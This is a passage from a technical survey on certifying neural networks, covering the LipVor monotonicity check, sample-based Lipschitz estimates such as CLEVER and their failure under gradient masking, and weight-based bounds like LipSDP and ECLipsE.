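The sum runs over the training points, and the penalty vanishes once the derivative is at least 0.1 at each of them. The penalty guarantees nothing about the derivative between the points. Even so, LipVor certified the network after this training for most of the randomly generated data sets. The paper details one case in which it did not, where the derivative was negative near time 0 around the middle of the rod, for x between 0.5 and 0.6.

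The weights of this network gave a bound of L = 17.58. Starting from the training points, LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 rounds. It continued to the limit of 700 rounds, finding 36 counterexamples in total and certifying 66.2% of the domain. The remaining third included places that the balls had not yet reached, so it was not necessarily faulty. Some of the 36 points may also have had a small positive derivative, since the threshold was 0.1.

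Further training then applied the penalty at the counterexamples as well as at the training points. An earlier method applied a similar penalty at random points, so it spent much of its effort on places that already satisfied the condition. After this fine-tuning at the counterexamples, LipVor certified the whole domain in 581 rounds.

The average error on the training data rose from 0.0091 to 0.0117, while the error on the test data fell from 0.0166 to 0.0158. The authors conclude that the network generalises slightly better than before. With only six test points, such a small difference is weak evidence of an improvement, but it does suggest that monotonicity did little harm to accuracy here.

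They propose repeating certification and fine-tuning until a network passes, but they do not prove that it eventually will. Removing one violation can create another elsewhere. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so L must be recomputed before the next run.

### Scores for job candidates

The second experiment uses a standard data set of 488 candidates for industrial jobs. Psychologists gave each candidate four scores from 1 to 9, and the network predicts an overall suitability rating on the same scale. An improvement in any of the four scores should raise the rating.

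The network had two hidden layers of 5 tanh units each. Polo-Molina and colleagues rescaled the inputs to between 0 and 1 and used the same penalty as before, along with weight decay, which discourages large weights. The network explained about 83% of the variance in the test data. Its Lipschitz bound was only 0.91, probably in part because of the weight decay. LipVor started from 10 random training points and certified monotonicity in all four inputs after 423 rounds, without fine-tuning.

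If the scores are always whole numbers, there are only 9⁴ = 6,561 possible candidates, and a computer could run the network on all of them and compare neighbours directly. For a network this small, that check would be simpler than LipVor, although LipVor needed about 433 samples and its certificate also covers fractional scores. The direct check can't be used for inputs such as income, which can take too many values to list.

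### Why the search ends

If LipVor stops at the first value below ε, it cannot run forever. Suppose all values so far are at least ε and the algorithm adds a corner v of sample p's cell. The ball around p has a radius of at least ε/L and does not contain v, so v is at least ε/L from p. No sample is closer to v than p is, so every sample is at least ε/L from v.

Any two added points are therefore at least ε/L apart, and open balls of radius ε/(2L) around them do not overlap. All these balls lie inside the domain Ω widened by ε/(2L) in every direction, which the paper writes as Ω̄. Their total volume cannot exceed the volume of Ω̄, so the number N of added points satisfies

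N ≤ vol(Ω̄) / vol(B),

where B is a ball of radius ε/(2L).

The published proof assumes that the spacing holds for all samples, including the starting ones. But the starting samples may be training points that lie close together or even coincide, so the formula bounds only the number of points that LipVor adds, and the starting samples must be added to get the total. The argument also fails for the variant that continues after a counterexample, because a sample with a value below ε has a smaller ball, so the next point can be closer to it. That variant needs a limit on the number of rounds, such as the 700 used in the heat experiment.

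The table below compares the formula with the experiments for ε = 0.1. The heat column assumes that time, like position, runs from 0 to 1, and uses the bound for the network before fine-tuning.

| | Heated rod | Job candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 2 | 4 |
| Lipschitz bound L | 17.58 | 0.91 |
| Guaranteed limit on added points | about 39,800 | about 33,300 |
| Rounds until certification | 581 | 423 |

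In both cases LipVor needed less than 2% of the guaranteed limit. The limit allows for a derivative that is barely above ε everywhere, but in practice the derivative is usually much larger over most of the domain. In the exact solution for the rod, the rate of warming rises from 0 towards 1. Where it is close to 1, a ball has a radius of about 0.057, ten times the minimum of 0.0057, so it covers a hundred times the area.

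The limit is still useful for judging how the amount of computation depends on L and ε. When ε is small compared with L, halving ε or doubling L multiplies the limit by about 4 with two inputs and by up to 16 with four inputs.

### Flat stretches and kinks

LipVor cannot certify a function that is monotone but flat somewhere, however many samples it takes, because f is zero at a flat point, so no certified ball can contain that point.

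The heated rod is an example. Its temperature obeys the equation uₜ = k · uₓₓ, where uₜ is the rate of warming, uₓₓ is the curvature of the temperature profile along the rod, and k is a constant. At time 0 the whole rod has the same temperature, so the curvature is zero and the interior is not yet warming. The exact solution therefore has a time derivative of zero along the starting line, and LipVor would reject it. This may also explain why the first network failed near time 0. To pass, a network has to predict faster warming at the start than occurs in the real rod.

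One way around the problem is to prove a slightly weaker result. Adding a small multiple η · xᵣ to the network's output raises the derivative by η everywhere and leaves L unchanged. If the original network is monotone with flat stretches, the modified network's derivative is at least η, and LipVor can certify it with ε = η. This proves that raising xᵣ by one unit lowers the original network's output by less than η, if at all. A bank could also deploy the modified network, which is strictly monotone.

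LipVor cannot certify networks with ReLU activations, for a different reason. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so the network's derivative jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. Two points on either side of a jump can be arbitrarily close while their derivatives differ by a fixed amount, so the derivative has no finite Lipschitz constant L. The recursion for L also fails there, since ρ″ does not exist at the kink. Activations such as tanh and the sigmoid avoid this problem because their second derivatives are continuous.

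Polo-Molina and colleagues suggest that LipVor could also certify that a network is convex, by checking that its second derivatives are positive. This works for a single input, but the condition is too weak for several inputs. For example, the function x² + 3xy + y² has second derivatives of 2 in both x and y, but it equals −x² along the line y = −x, so it curves downwards there. With several inputs, one would have to apply LipVor to the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix of second derivatives, and bound that eigenvalue's Lipschitz constant through the third derivatives.

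### Integer programming for ReLU networks

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, certify networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which LipVor excludes. They use mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimisation with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

A network with one hidden layer shows why integers help. Each ReLU unit is either off or on, which a variable sₖ can record as 0 or 1. Once all the units are fixed, the network is linear, and its derivative with respect to xᵣ is

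Σ vₖ · wₖᵣ · sₖ,

where wₖᵣ is the weight from input r to unit k and vₖ is the weight from unit k to the output. The solver looks for the smallest value of this sum over all on-off patterns that some input in the domain produces. If the smallest value is zero or more, the network is monotone, flat stretches included. If it is negative, the solver has found a region where the output falls.

This approach needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a threshold ε. But the number of patterns can double with each additional unit, and Polo-Molina and colleagues object that solving the resulting problem takes a lot of computation. The amount of computation LipVor needs depends instead on the number of inputs and on L. Adding units increases it only by raising L or slowing each evaluation. A wide network with three inputs and smooth activations therefore suits LipVor, while a small ReLU network with thirty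 inputs suits integer programming. A ReLU network as small as the one in the employee experiment, with 10 hidden units, has at most 1,024 patterns, and a computer could check all of them.

Liu and colleagues also combine certification with training. They penalise violations and gradually increase the penalty until the network passes certification. The LipVor approach keeps the penalty fixed and also applies it at the counterexamples. In both cases the proof comes from the final check, so the training can use any heuristic.

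### Networks that are monotone by construction

A designer who can choose the architecture can avoid the check by making every weight positive and every activation increasing. The network is then increasing, because sums and compositions of increasing functions are increasing. But when they introduced LipVor, Polo-Molina and colleagues argued that architectures with guaranteed monotonicity can be very restrictive or hard to implement.

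Three months later, the same authors proposed *MonoKAN* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024), a network that is monotone by construction. It builds on the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which puts an adjustable curve on each connection instead of the single number used in an ordinary network. MonoKAN makes these curves out of cubic pieces that satisfy simple conditions for monotonicity, and combines them with positive weights. In their tests, it predicted more accurately than the leading monotone versions of ordinary networks on most benchmarks. This weakens the accuracy argument for certifying an unconstrained network, although the comparison was with other monotone networks.

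MonoKAN's guarantee holds only for some parameter values, so training has to keep the parameters within that set. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, remove this restriction. A curve of the type they use increases if its coefficients are in increasing order, so they define each coefficient as the previous one plus the exponential of a free parameter. Because an exponential is always positive, the coefficients stay in order whatever values training produces. They make the weights positive in the same way.

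Their network performed about as well as the best monotone competitors on public data. For example, it reached 69.6% accuracy on one data set, against 69.5% for the best competitor, and 89.6% against 91.3% on a heart disease data set. In a test with artificial monotone functions of six inputs, its median squared error was 0.05, compared with 16,063 for the unconstrained version of the same architecture. An error that large suggests that training failed for the unconstrained version, so the comparison is poor evidence of how much monotonicity helps in general.

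These architectures need no samples, so the number of inputs does not limit the guarantee. Krasnov and colleagues' benchmarks include chest X-rays, whereas the 2024 LipVor experiments have two and four inputs, and exact Voronoi diagrams become impractical at around ten inputs. LipVor's advantage is that it can check an existing network, such as one that a bank already uses or a supplier has trained.

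However, the supplier would have to hand over the weights. Polo-Molina and colleagues present LipVor as a method for black-box models, which one can run but not inspect, and the Voronoi test itself needs only sampled values and L. An auditor without exact derivatives can estimate f by dividing the change in g over a small step h by h. This estimate differs from f by at most L · h/2, so the auditor can subtract that amount from each estimate. But this correction also uses L, and in both experiments L came from the weights. An auditor who can only run the model would have to get L in some other way.

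## Estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples: CLEVER and its relatives

An auditor who can run a model but not read its weights might try to estimate L from the outputs, and several methods do this. With any of them, finitely many exact evaluations can prove a lower bound on the best Lipschitz constant, but never an upper bound.

To see why, take any function f that fits the data, and a point z whose nearest sample is at a distance ρ > 0. Subtract a narrow spike of height A and radius w, with w < ρ:

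f(x) − A · max(0, 1 − ‖x − z‖/w).

The new function agrees with f at every sample, because the spike does not reach any of them. But its Lipschitz constant is at least A/w minus the Lipschitz constant of f, and this bound grows without limit as w shrinks. Measuring gradients at the samples would not reveal the spike either, since the two functions are equal near each sample.

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, gives the same reason: the constant is a supremum over the whole domain, so nobody can estimate an upper bound on it without sampling every point. Choosing the samples more cleverly does not help. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, study algorithms that search for the maximum of a function with an unknown Lipschitz constant. They show that for any such algorithm, any number of evaluations, any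 gap and any probability below 1, some Lipschitz function has a maximum that exceeds the best value found by at least that gap, with at least that probability.

Every estimator of L therefore needs an extra assumption that excludes narrow spikes or makes them improbable.

### The largest slope between samples

The simplest estimator is the slope estimate,

S = max over i ≠ j of |f(pᵢ) − f(pⱼ)| / ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖.

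With exact evaluations, S never exceeds the best constant, and it approaches that constant as the samples fill the domain. A common variant multiplies S by a factor r > 1. The result is a valid L only if the best constant is at most r times S. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, traces this variant to work by Strongin in 1973.

In high dimensions, S can fall far short. Malherbe and Vayatis prove that for any function with Lipschitz constant k on the unit cube, the slope between two random points exceeds t · k with probability at most 5 · exp(−c · d · t²), where d is the number of inputs and c is a fixed positive number. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ on a cube with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a small image, has a best constant of 1. Two random points typically differ by about 0.4 in the first coordinate but are more than 11 apart overall,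 so the slope between them is about 0.04.

Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If two samples are 0.001 apart and each value can be wrong by 0.1, noise alone can produce a slope of 200. One remedy is to subtract 2e from each output difference, where e is an upper bound on the noise. As Huang notes, if e is too small, the estimate goes to infinity as samples accumulate. If e is too large, the estimate settles below the best constant.

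Malherbe and Vayatis's own search algorithm, AdaLIPO, rounds S up to the next value on a fixed grid, such as 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on. The rounded estimate can be valid even though S itself is slightly too low. Let k be the smallest valid value on the grid, and k′ the grid value just below it. If any pair of samples has a slope above k′, the rounded estimate is at least k. From t random samples one can form t/2 separate pairs (rounding down if t is odd), so

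P(the estimate is valid) ≥ 1 − (1 − Γ)^(t/2),

where Γ is the probability that a random pair has a slope above k′. If Γ is 1%, then 1,000 samples give a valid estimate with a probability of at least 99.3%. If Γ is one in a million, the formula guarantees only 0.05%. Γ is always positive, so the estimate eventually becomes valid, but Γ depends on the unknown function. Someone who has only the samples cannot tell which case applies.

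### Extrapolating to the endpoint

In 1996, Wood and Zhang proposed a way to extrapolate beyond the largest slope in the data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a version for recorded data. One draws n pairs of samples, keeps the largest slope, and repeats this m times. One then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the m maxima. Its cumulative distribution function is

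G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

The parameters b and c set its scale and shape, and a is its right endpoint, which no maximum can exceed. The fitted a is the estimate of L.

A simpler distribution shows how such extrapolation can work. Suppose slopes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and L. The largest of ten slopes then averages 10L/11. If the observed maxima average 2, a reasonable estimate of L is 2.2, which may be larger than any slope in the data.

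The reverse Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, as the number of independent draws grows, their suitably rescaled maximum can converge to only three types of distribution, if it converges at all. Only the reverse Weibull type has a finite right endpoint, so it is a natural choice for a Lipschitz function, whose slopes are bounded. But bounded slopes do not guarantee this type, because slopes near the upper limit can be so rare that another type applies. Even when the theorem applies, it does not give the batch size needed for a good fit.

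Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, estimate the density of the sampled slopes without choosing a family of distributions. They place a small smooth bump at each slope and add the bumps up. Their estimate of L is the largest slope at which this density exceeds a small threshold. They need L for a controller that must be safe everywhere, so they also assume that the function reaches its maximum steepness within the convex hull of the data. The data alone cannot confirm this assumption, but it holds for 1.5 · sin(q) if the hull contains zero.

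### CLEVER

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) adapted the extreme-value method to image classifiers. They wanted a measure of robustness that did not depend on any particular attack. An attack searches for an adversarial example, a slightly changed input that the network misclassifies. A guarantee requires a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification, but a successful attack gives only an upper bound.

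Their score is called CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. Let x₀ be an image that the network assigns to class c, let j be another class, and let g be the score of class c minus the score of class j. If L is a Lipschitz constant of g on the ball of radius R around x₀, then class j cannot overtake class c within a distance of

min(g(x₀)/L, R).

This is the certified ball from the first section, cut off at R because L is valid only up to that distance. CLEVER replaces L with an estimate:

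1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball of radius R = 5 around x₀.
2. Compute the norm of the gradient of g at each point, and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima by maximum likelihood, and take its endpoint â.
5. Report min(g(x₀)/â, R) as the score for class j.

The score against all classes is the smallest of the scores against the individual classes. The norm used for the gradient must be dual to the norm used for distance. For example, if distance is the largest change in any one pixel, the gradient's norm must be the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

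Gradients are the main improvement on the slope method. A gradient gives the steepest slope at a point, whereas the slope between two random images, which are far apart, averages over everything in between. The difference shows in the table, which gives average Euclidean distances for a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, aimed at a randomly chosen class. The last column applies the same score formula to Wood and Zhang's estimate. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR small colour photographs and ImageNet larger ones. A bounded ReLU is a ReLU with a fixed cap on its output, and was intended as a defence.

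| Network | Smallest change found by the attack | CLEVER score | Score from slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 5 (the cap) |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 5 (the cap) |
| CIFAR, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | – |

A true lower bound can never exceed the size of the change found by an attack. The slope-based score exceeds this limit by a wide margin. CLEVER usually stays within it, but exceeded it on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and on at most 4% for MobileNet and ResNet-50. Weng and colleagues say the excess for Inception-v3 was usually small.

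CLEVER fails more clearly on the bounded-ReLU network, where even the average score is above the average distance at which the attack succeeded. The score was double that of the undefended network, yet the attack succeeded with slightly smaller changes. Weng and colleagues interpret the higher score as evidence that the defence worked, but more likely the cap made more of the sampled gradients small.

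The CLEVER paper used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far data stray from a proposed distribution, to check that the reverse Weibull distribution was appropriate. For nearly all images, the test did not reject the fit. This is weak evidence for the endpoint, because a test on the observed maxima gives little information about steeper gradients that no batch contained. The test also rejects too rarely when the distribution's parameters are estimated from the same data.

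The number of samples is also small for the size of the ball. If the steepest gradients occupy a millionth of its volume, all 512,000 samples miss them with a probability of about 60%. High dimension also makes the coverage very uneven. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and in a ball of that dimension, all but about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. Almost all points drawn uniformly from the ball are therefore at a distance of nearly 5 from the image, while the successful attacks on the convolutional CIFAR network changed images by about 0.4 on average.

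### Gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a network g:

f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(cx)/c.

Here ceil rounds up to a whole number, so h rounds each input up to a multiple of 1/c. With c = 255, this barely changes an image, and the network remains about as easy to fool as before. But h is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient of f is zero at almost every point. The gradients CLEVER samples are therefore all zero, as they would be if f were constant, and CLEVER gives f a high robustness score.

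CLEVER is intended only for Lipschitz functions, and the staircase is not Lipschitz, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, but as the ramps become narrower, the probability that any sample lands on one approaches zero. This is the same argument as the spike argument, applied to a function that someone could easily build into a real network.

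Masking can also happen by accident. A sigmoid unit with a very large input has a slope so close to zero that the computer may round it to exactly zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user cannot tell from a good score whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They argue that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know about any staircase and can work around it. Since h(x) is close to x, they ignore h when computing gradients and use the gradient of g at h(x). They tested this on a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet, adding either JPEG compression or a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour channel. Against the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without either step, 0.115 with compression and 0.102 with fewer bits, so the masking no longer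 raised the score.

The reply deals with masks that the user knows about, but not with accidental masking in an unfamiliar network. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows about the mask might get reasonable estimates, for example by removing the staircase. The new score also describes g rather than f, and f still has jumps. With 3 bits per channel, a tiny change in a pixel can move the network's input by 32 of the 256 brightness levels.

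A second score in the same paper is based on curvature. It starts from the gradient at x₀ and uses an estimate of the largest second derivative nearby to bound how much the gradient can change. On a CIFAR network with tanh units, this score averaged 0.026 against the runner-up class, compared with 0.024 for the original. It has the same weakness, because a sampled maximum of the second derivative can also be too low.

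CLEVER is still useful for comparing networks or suggesting where a stronger attack might exist. Luo and colleagues include it in their 2026 review as a method of estimating robustness. But a proof needs a bound on L that also covers the points between the samples. Such a bound can be derived from the network's weights, as the next section explains.

### What a bound on the second derivatives buys

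A function with a narrow spike must have a large second derivative, because its slope changes sharply over a short distance. A known bound on the second derivatives therefore limits how steep the function can become between samples.

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, determine how many samples one then needs. Suppose that the domain is a cube with side M in d dimensions and that no second partial derivative exceeds K in absolute value. To estimate the best constant to within ε for every such function, any method needs at least

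n ≥ (M · K / (20 · ε))^d

exact evaluations. With M = 1, K = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 5^d. That gives 25 evaluations for two inputs, 625 for four and almost 10 million for ten. Their own method achieves the same rate up to a constant factor, so the exponential growth is unavoidable under this assumption alone.

The method, called LCLS, divides the cube into small cubes and evaluates the function at several points in each. It then fits a plane to the values in each small cube by least squares, and the plane's coefficients approximate the gradient. The length of the longest coefficient vector is the estimate of L. In Huang's tests on four functions, slope estimates needed somewhat fewer samples, but LCLS needed less computing time. LCLS takes time proportional to n, while the slope estimate takes time proportional to n² because it compares every pair of samples.

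LCLS also averages out noise, but noise still makes the problem much harder. For a permitted error ε and d inputs, the required number of samples grows as (1/ε)^d with exact data and slightly faster than (1/ε)^(d+4) with Gaussian noise. With two inputs, halving ε takes 4 times as many exact samples or more than 64 times as many noisy ones.

A known K can also turn exact data into a valid upper bound on L. Huang does this by adding a constant times M · K / n^(1/d) to the LCLS estimate. If exact gradients are available, the covering radius r from the first section gives a simple version. The matrix of second derivatives has norm at most dK, so the gradient can change by at most dK · r between any point and its nearest sample. Hence, on a convex domain,

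L ≤ (the largest sampled gradient norm) + dK · r.

This is a proof, but it requires K. LipVor's bound on the second derivatives could provide it if the weights are available. An auditor who can only run the model has the same difficulty as before, because finitely many outputs cannot bound K or L.

### Estimates in recent work

Later work has improved the sampling without removing this limit. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, sample gradients more often where they are likely to be large. Their algorithm divides the domain into regions and scores each by the largest gradient norm found there, plus a bonus that is bigger for regions with few samples or variable gradients. It always samples next in the highest-scoring region and occasionally splits that region in two.

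The paper states that its estimate is always a lower bound on L. In its tests, adaptive sampling came closer to the true constant than uniform sampling with the same number of evaluations. The paper also compares its estimates with those of LipSDP, which computes an upper bound from the weights, and concludes that the upper bound is very loose. On one of the larger networks, LipSDP's value was 356% higher than the sampled estimate. But no exact value was available for that network, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from LipSDP overestimating L and how much from sampling underestimating it.

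Keslin's paper concerns noisy simulations, where noise can make even the slope estimate too high. For each candidate value λ, the method tests whether any function with Lipschitz constant λ fits the measurements within plausible noise. The smallest λ that passes is a lower confidence bound on the true constant (at the 95% level, for example), despite the word "upper" in the paper's title. As random samples accumulate, the method eventually rules out every λ below the true constant.

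Keslin suggests that lowering the confidence level raises the bound, so that it exceeds the true constant more often. This is a risky way to get an upper bound. At the lowest confidence levels, the function must pass almost exactly through the measured averages, so the bound approaches the largest slope between them. Any excess over the true constant then comes from noise, and the bound would not account for a spike between the samples.

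The Weibull fit is also still used. The paper on safe exploration calls the estimated constant critical prior knowledge for its method and recommends using the fit to get it from recorded data. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025), which certifies the stability of networks of interacting systems, checks the fit with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and can then compute a confidence bound from the standard error of the endpoint. This bound accounts for random error in the fitted endpoint but assumes that the reverse Weibull distribution is correct.

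*Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) also estimates the Lipschitz constant from data, using a formula of the form L ≥ (a quantity)/(the largest distance between two data points). This gives only a lower limit on L, but a guaranteed error bound needs an upper limit.

### Property testing

A few evaluations cannot establish the Lipschitz condition, so property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, guarantees something weaker. A function is ε-far from the condition if one would have to change its values on at least a fraction ε of the domain to give it the constant L. A typical tester always accepts a function that has the constant L and rejects any ε-far function with probability at least 2/3. The chance that ten independent runs all accept an ε-far function is therefore at most 1 in 59,000. The tester may accept or reject a function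 that violates the condition but is not ε-far, so it may accept one with an enormous spike if the spike occupies less than a fraction ε of the domain.

Acceptance can still support a weaker certificate. If f is not ε-far, some function f̃ with constant L agrees with f on more than a fraction 1 − ε of the domain. If the samples all lie where f and f̃ agree, and their certified balls cover the domain, then f̃ is positive everywhere and f is positive except perhaps on a fraction ε of the domain.

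Random samples give a similar guarantee without L. If f is positive at 3,000 points drawn independently and uniformly from the domain, then with 95% confidence f is positive on at least 99.9% of it. Testing L is therefore a roundabout way to show that f is positive on nearly all of the domain, and neither method rules out a small region where f is negative.

### A false certificate and a safety factor

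Consider the function

f(x) = 1 + x/2 − max(0, 2 − 40 · |x − 0.5|)

on [0, 1], sampled at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The last term is a narrow dip between 0.45 and 0.55, so it affects none of the samples. Their values are 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, and the slope between any two of them is 0.5.

Every point is within 0.1 of a sample, so with L = 0.5 the rule from the first section gives f(x) ≥ 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. This wrongly implies that f is positive, since f(0.5) = −0.75 and f is negative from about 0.481 to 0.519. The best Lipschitz constant for f is 40.5, which is 81 times the estimate.

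Suppose the auditor multiplies the estimate by 10 to be safe. Then L = 5 and the lower bound is 0.5, which is still positive, so the rule still issues a false certificate. A factor of 20 gives L = 10 and a lower bound of 0, so the certificate fails, as it should. But the rule would then also reject the line 1 + x/2, which has the same sampled values and is positive everywhere.

Sometimes no factor is large enough. If f were 1 minus the same dip, all six values would be 1, so the slope estimate and every multiple of it would be 0. *On using estimates of Lipschitz constants in global optimization* (Hansen, Jaumard and Lu, 1992) presents a class of one-variable functions for which a search based on such a multiple misses the global optimum, however large the multiple is.

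A safety factor helps when some samples fall where the function is nearly at its steepest, so that the estimate is only slightly low. This may be common for smooth functions with few inputs. The certificate for a controlled system in a later section relies on a slope estimate. But the factor also increases L, and a larger L requires more samples, as it does for LipVor.

Justifying a particular factor requires some knowledge of f between the samples. In one dimension, suppose the second derivative is at most K in absolute value and neighbouring samples are a distance s apart, with a sample at each end of the domain. The slope between two neighbours is the average derivative over the interval between them, and the derivative anywhere in that interval differs from this average by at most K · s/2. So if S is the slope estimate, L ≤ S + K · s/2. With S = 0.5, s = 0.2 and K = 5, this gives L ≤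 1, so a factor of 2 is enough.

The function with the dip does not satisfy this assumption. Even with its corners rounded, its slope would have to rise from about −40 to about 40 within a distance of 0.1, which requires a K of at least 800. The bound on L would then be at least 80.5, and the certificate would correctly fail.

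## Bounding the Lipschitz constant from a network's weights: a formally verified certifier

Samples can miss a narrow dip, but a network can only produce one if its weights are large enough. The function with the dip in the last example has a best Lipschitz constant of 40.5. The product of the layer norms is never below the best constant, so it is at least 40.5 for any ReLU network that computes this function. An auditor who can read the weights can therefore prove an upper bound on L without sampling, though the bound may be far above the best constant.

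### How loose the product can be

If a network has two ReLU layers without biases, with weight matrices diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2), each matrix has norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4. But the network's output is (2 · ReLU(x₁), 2 · ReLU(x₂)), so its best Lipschitz constant is 2. A stack of ten such pairs has a product of 4¹⁰ and a best constant of 2¹⁰, so the product bound is 1,024 times too large.

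Rescaling closes the gap in this example. Since ReLU(cx) = c · ReLU(x) for positive c, halving the weights entering a unit and doubling those leaving it does not change the network's output. Doing this to the first hidden unit turns the matrices into diag(1, 1) and diag(2, 2), whose norms multiply to 2.

Rescaling does not always help. Kuang, Xu and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026). The product is a million, but the output is always zero because the outer ReLU's input is never positive. They cite measurements in which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

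Some of the looseness comes from using the wrong constant for the activation. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid a constant of 1, when the correct value is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction alone divides the product by about a million.

### Why nobody computes the best constant

In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Virmaux and Scaman (2018) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-layer ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant of at most a given number. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size.

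Approximating the constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, consider networks with d inputs and two norms other than the Euclidean one. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three-layer networks, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any factor unless P = NP, including for the Euclidean norm. The example with the million suggests why. An approximation within any factor must return zero when the constant is zero, so it would have to determine whether a final ReLU ever switches on.

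The same paper shows that solving the two-layer problem exactly takes time with an exponent that grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, again assuming the exponential time hypothesis. These results concern the worst case, and a fast method can still return a valid upper bound for every network and a tight one for many.

### Semidefinite programming

One way to get tighter bounds is to use the fact that common activations never decrease as their input grows. If the input to a ReLU changes by Δv, its output changes by some Δz between 0 and Δv, so Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which combines these inequalities, one per unit, into a proof of a Lipschitz bound.

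Take f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), and let Δz₁ and Δz₂ be the changes in the two units. The product bound is √13 · √2, or about 5.1, and the best rescaling lowers it only to 5. But the following identity holds:

9Δx² − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)² = 2Δz₁(3Δx − Δz₁) + 3Δz₂(2Δx − Δz₂) + (3Δx − Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + Δz₂².

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the ReLU inequality, and the last two are squares. The output therefore changes by at most 3|Δx|, so L = 3 is valid. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, finds the multipliers (2 and 3 here) that prove the smallest bound.

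The best constant of this f is 1. The method does not find this value because it ignores biases. Adding a bias to the second unit gives ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which has slope 3 between 0 and 0.5, so no bound below 3 holds for all biases. Kuang and colleagues prove that ignoring biases can make semidefinite bounds arbitrarily loose.

LipSDP solves one large problem for the whole network, which becomes slow as networks get deeper. A later method, ECLipsE, solves a small problem for each layer in turn, so its running time grows only linearly with depth.

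### Bounds over a small region

The other main method, bound propagation, does use biases. Layer by layer, it calculates a range that contains every value each unit can take over a chosen region. On the interval [1, 2], both ReLUs in f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) receive only positive numbers, so both have slope 1 and bound propagation finds the exact constant, 1. On [−1, 1], either unit can be on or off, and the ranges do not improve the bound.

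*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) combines the two routes. For a ball around a chosen input, it bounds how fast each unit's input can change, multiplies that bound by the ball's radius to get a range, and finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation over that range. It then uses these slopes in a small semidefinite problem to bound the next layer. The table shows the results for a random ReLU network with 5 inputs and 20 layers of 60 units. The last two bounds hold only on a ball of radius 1.

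| Method | Bound on L | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 2,694 | – |
| LipSDP | 1.6 | 211 s |
| ECLipsE | 4.8 | 37 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 3.8 | 55 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, fastest version | 22.6 | 0.3 s |

LipSDP gives the tightest bound here, even though that bound holds for all inputs. With 25 layers, the local method gives a tighter bound than LipSDP, probably because that network is almost flat on the ball. Its bound is 0.002, computed in 36 seconds, while LipSDP's is 7.9, computed in 417 seconds.

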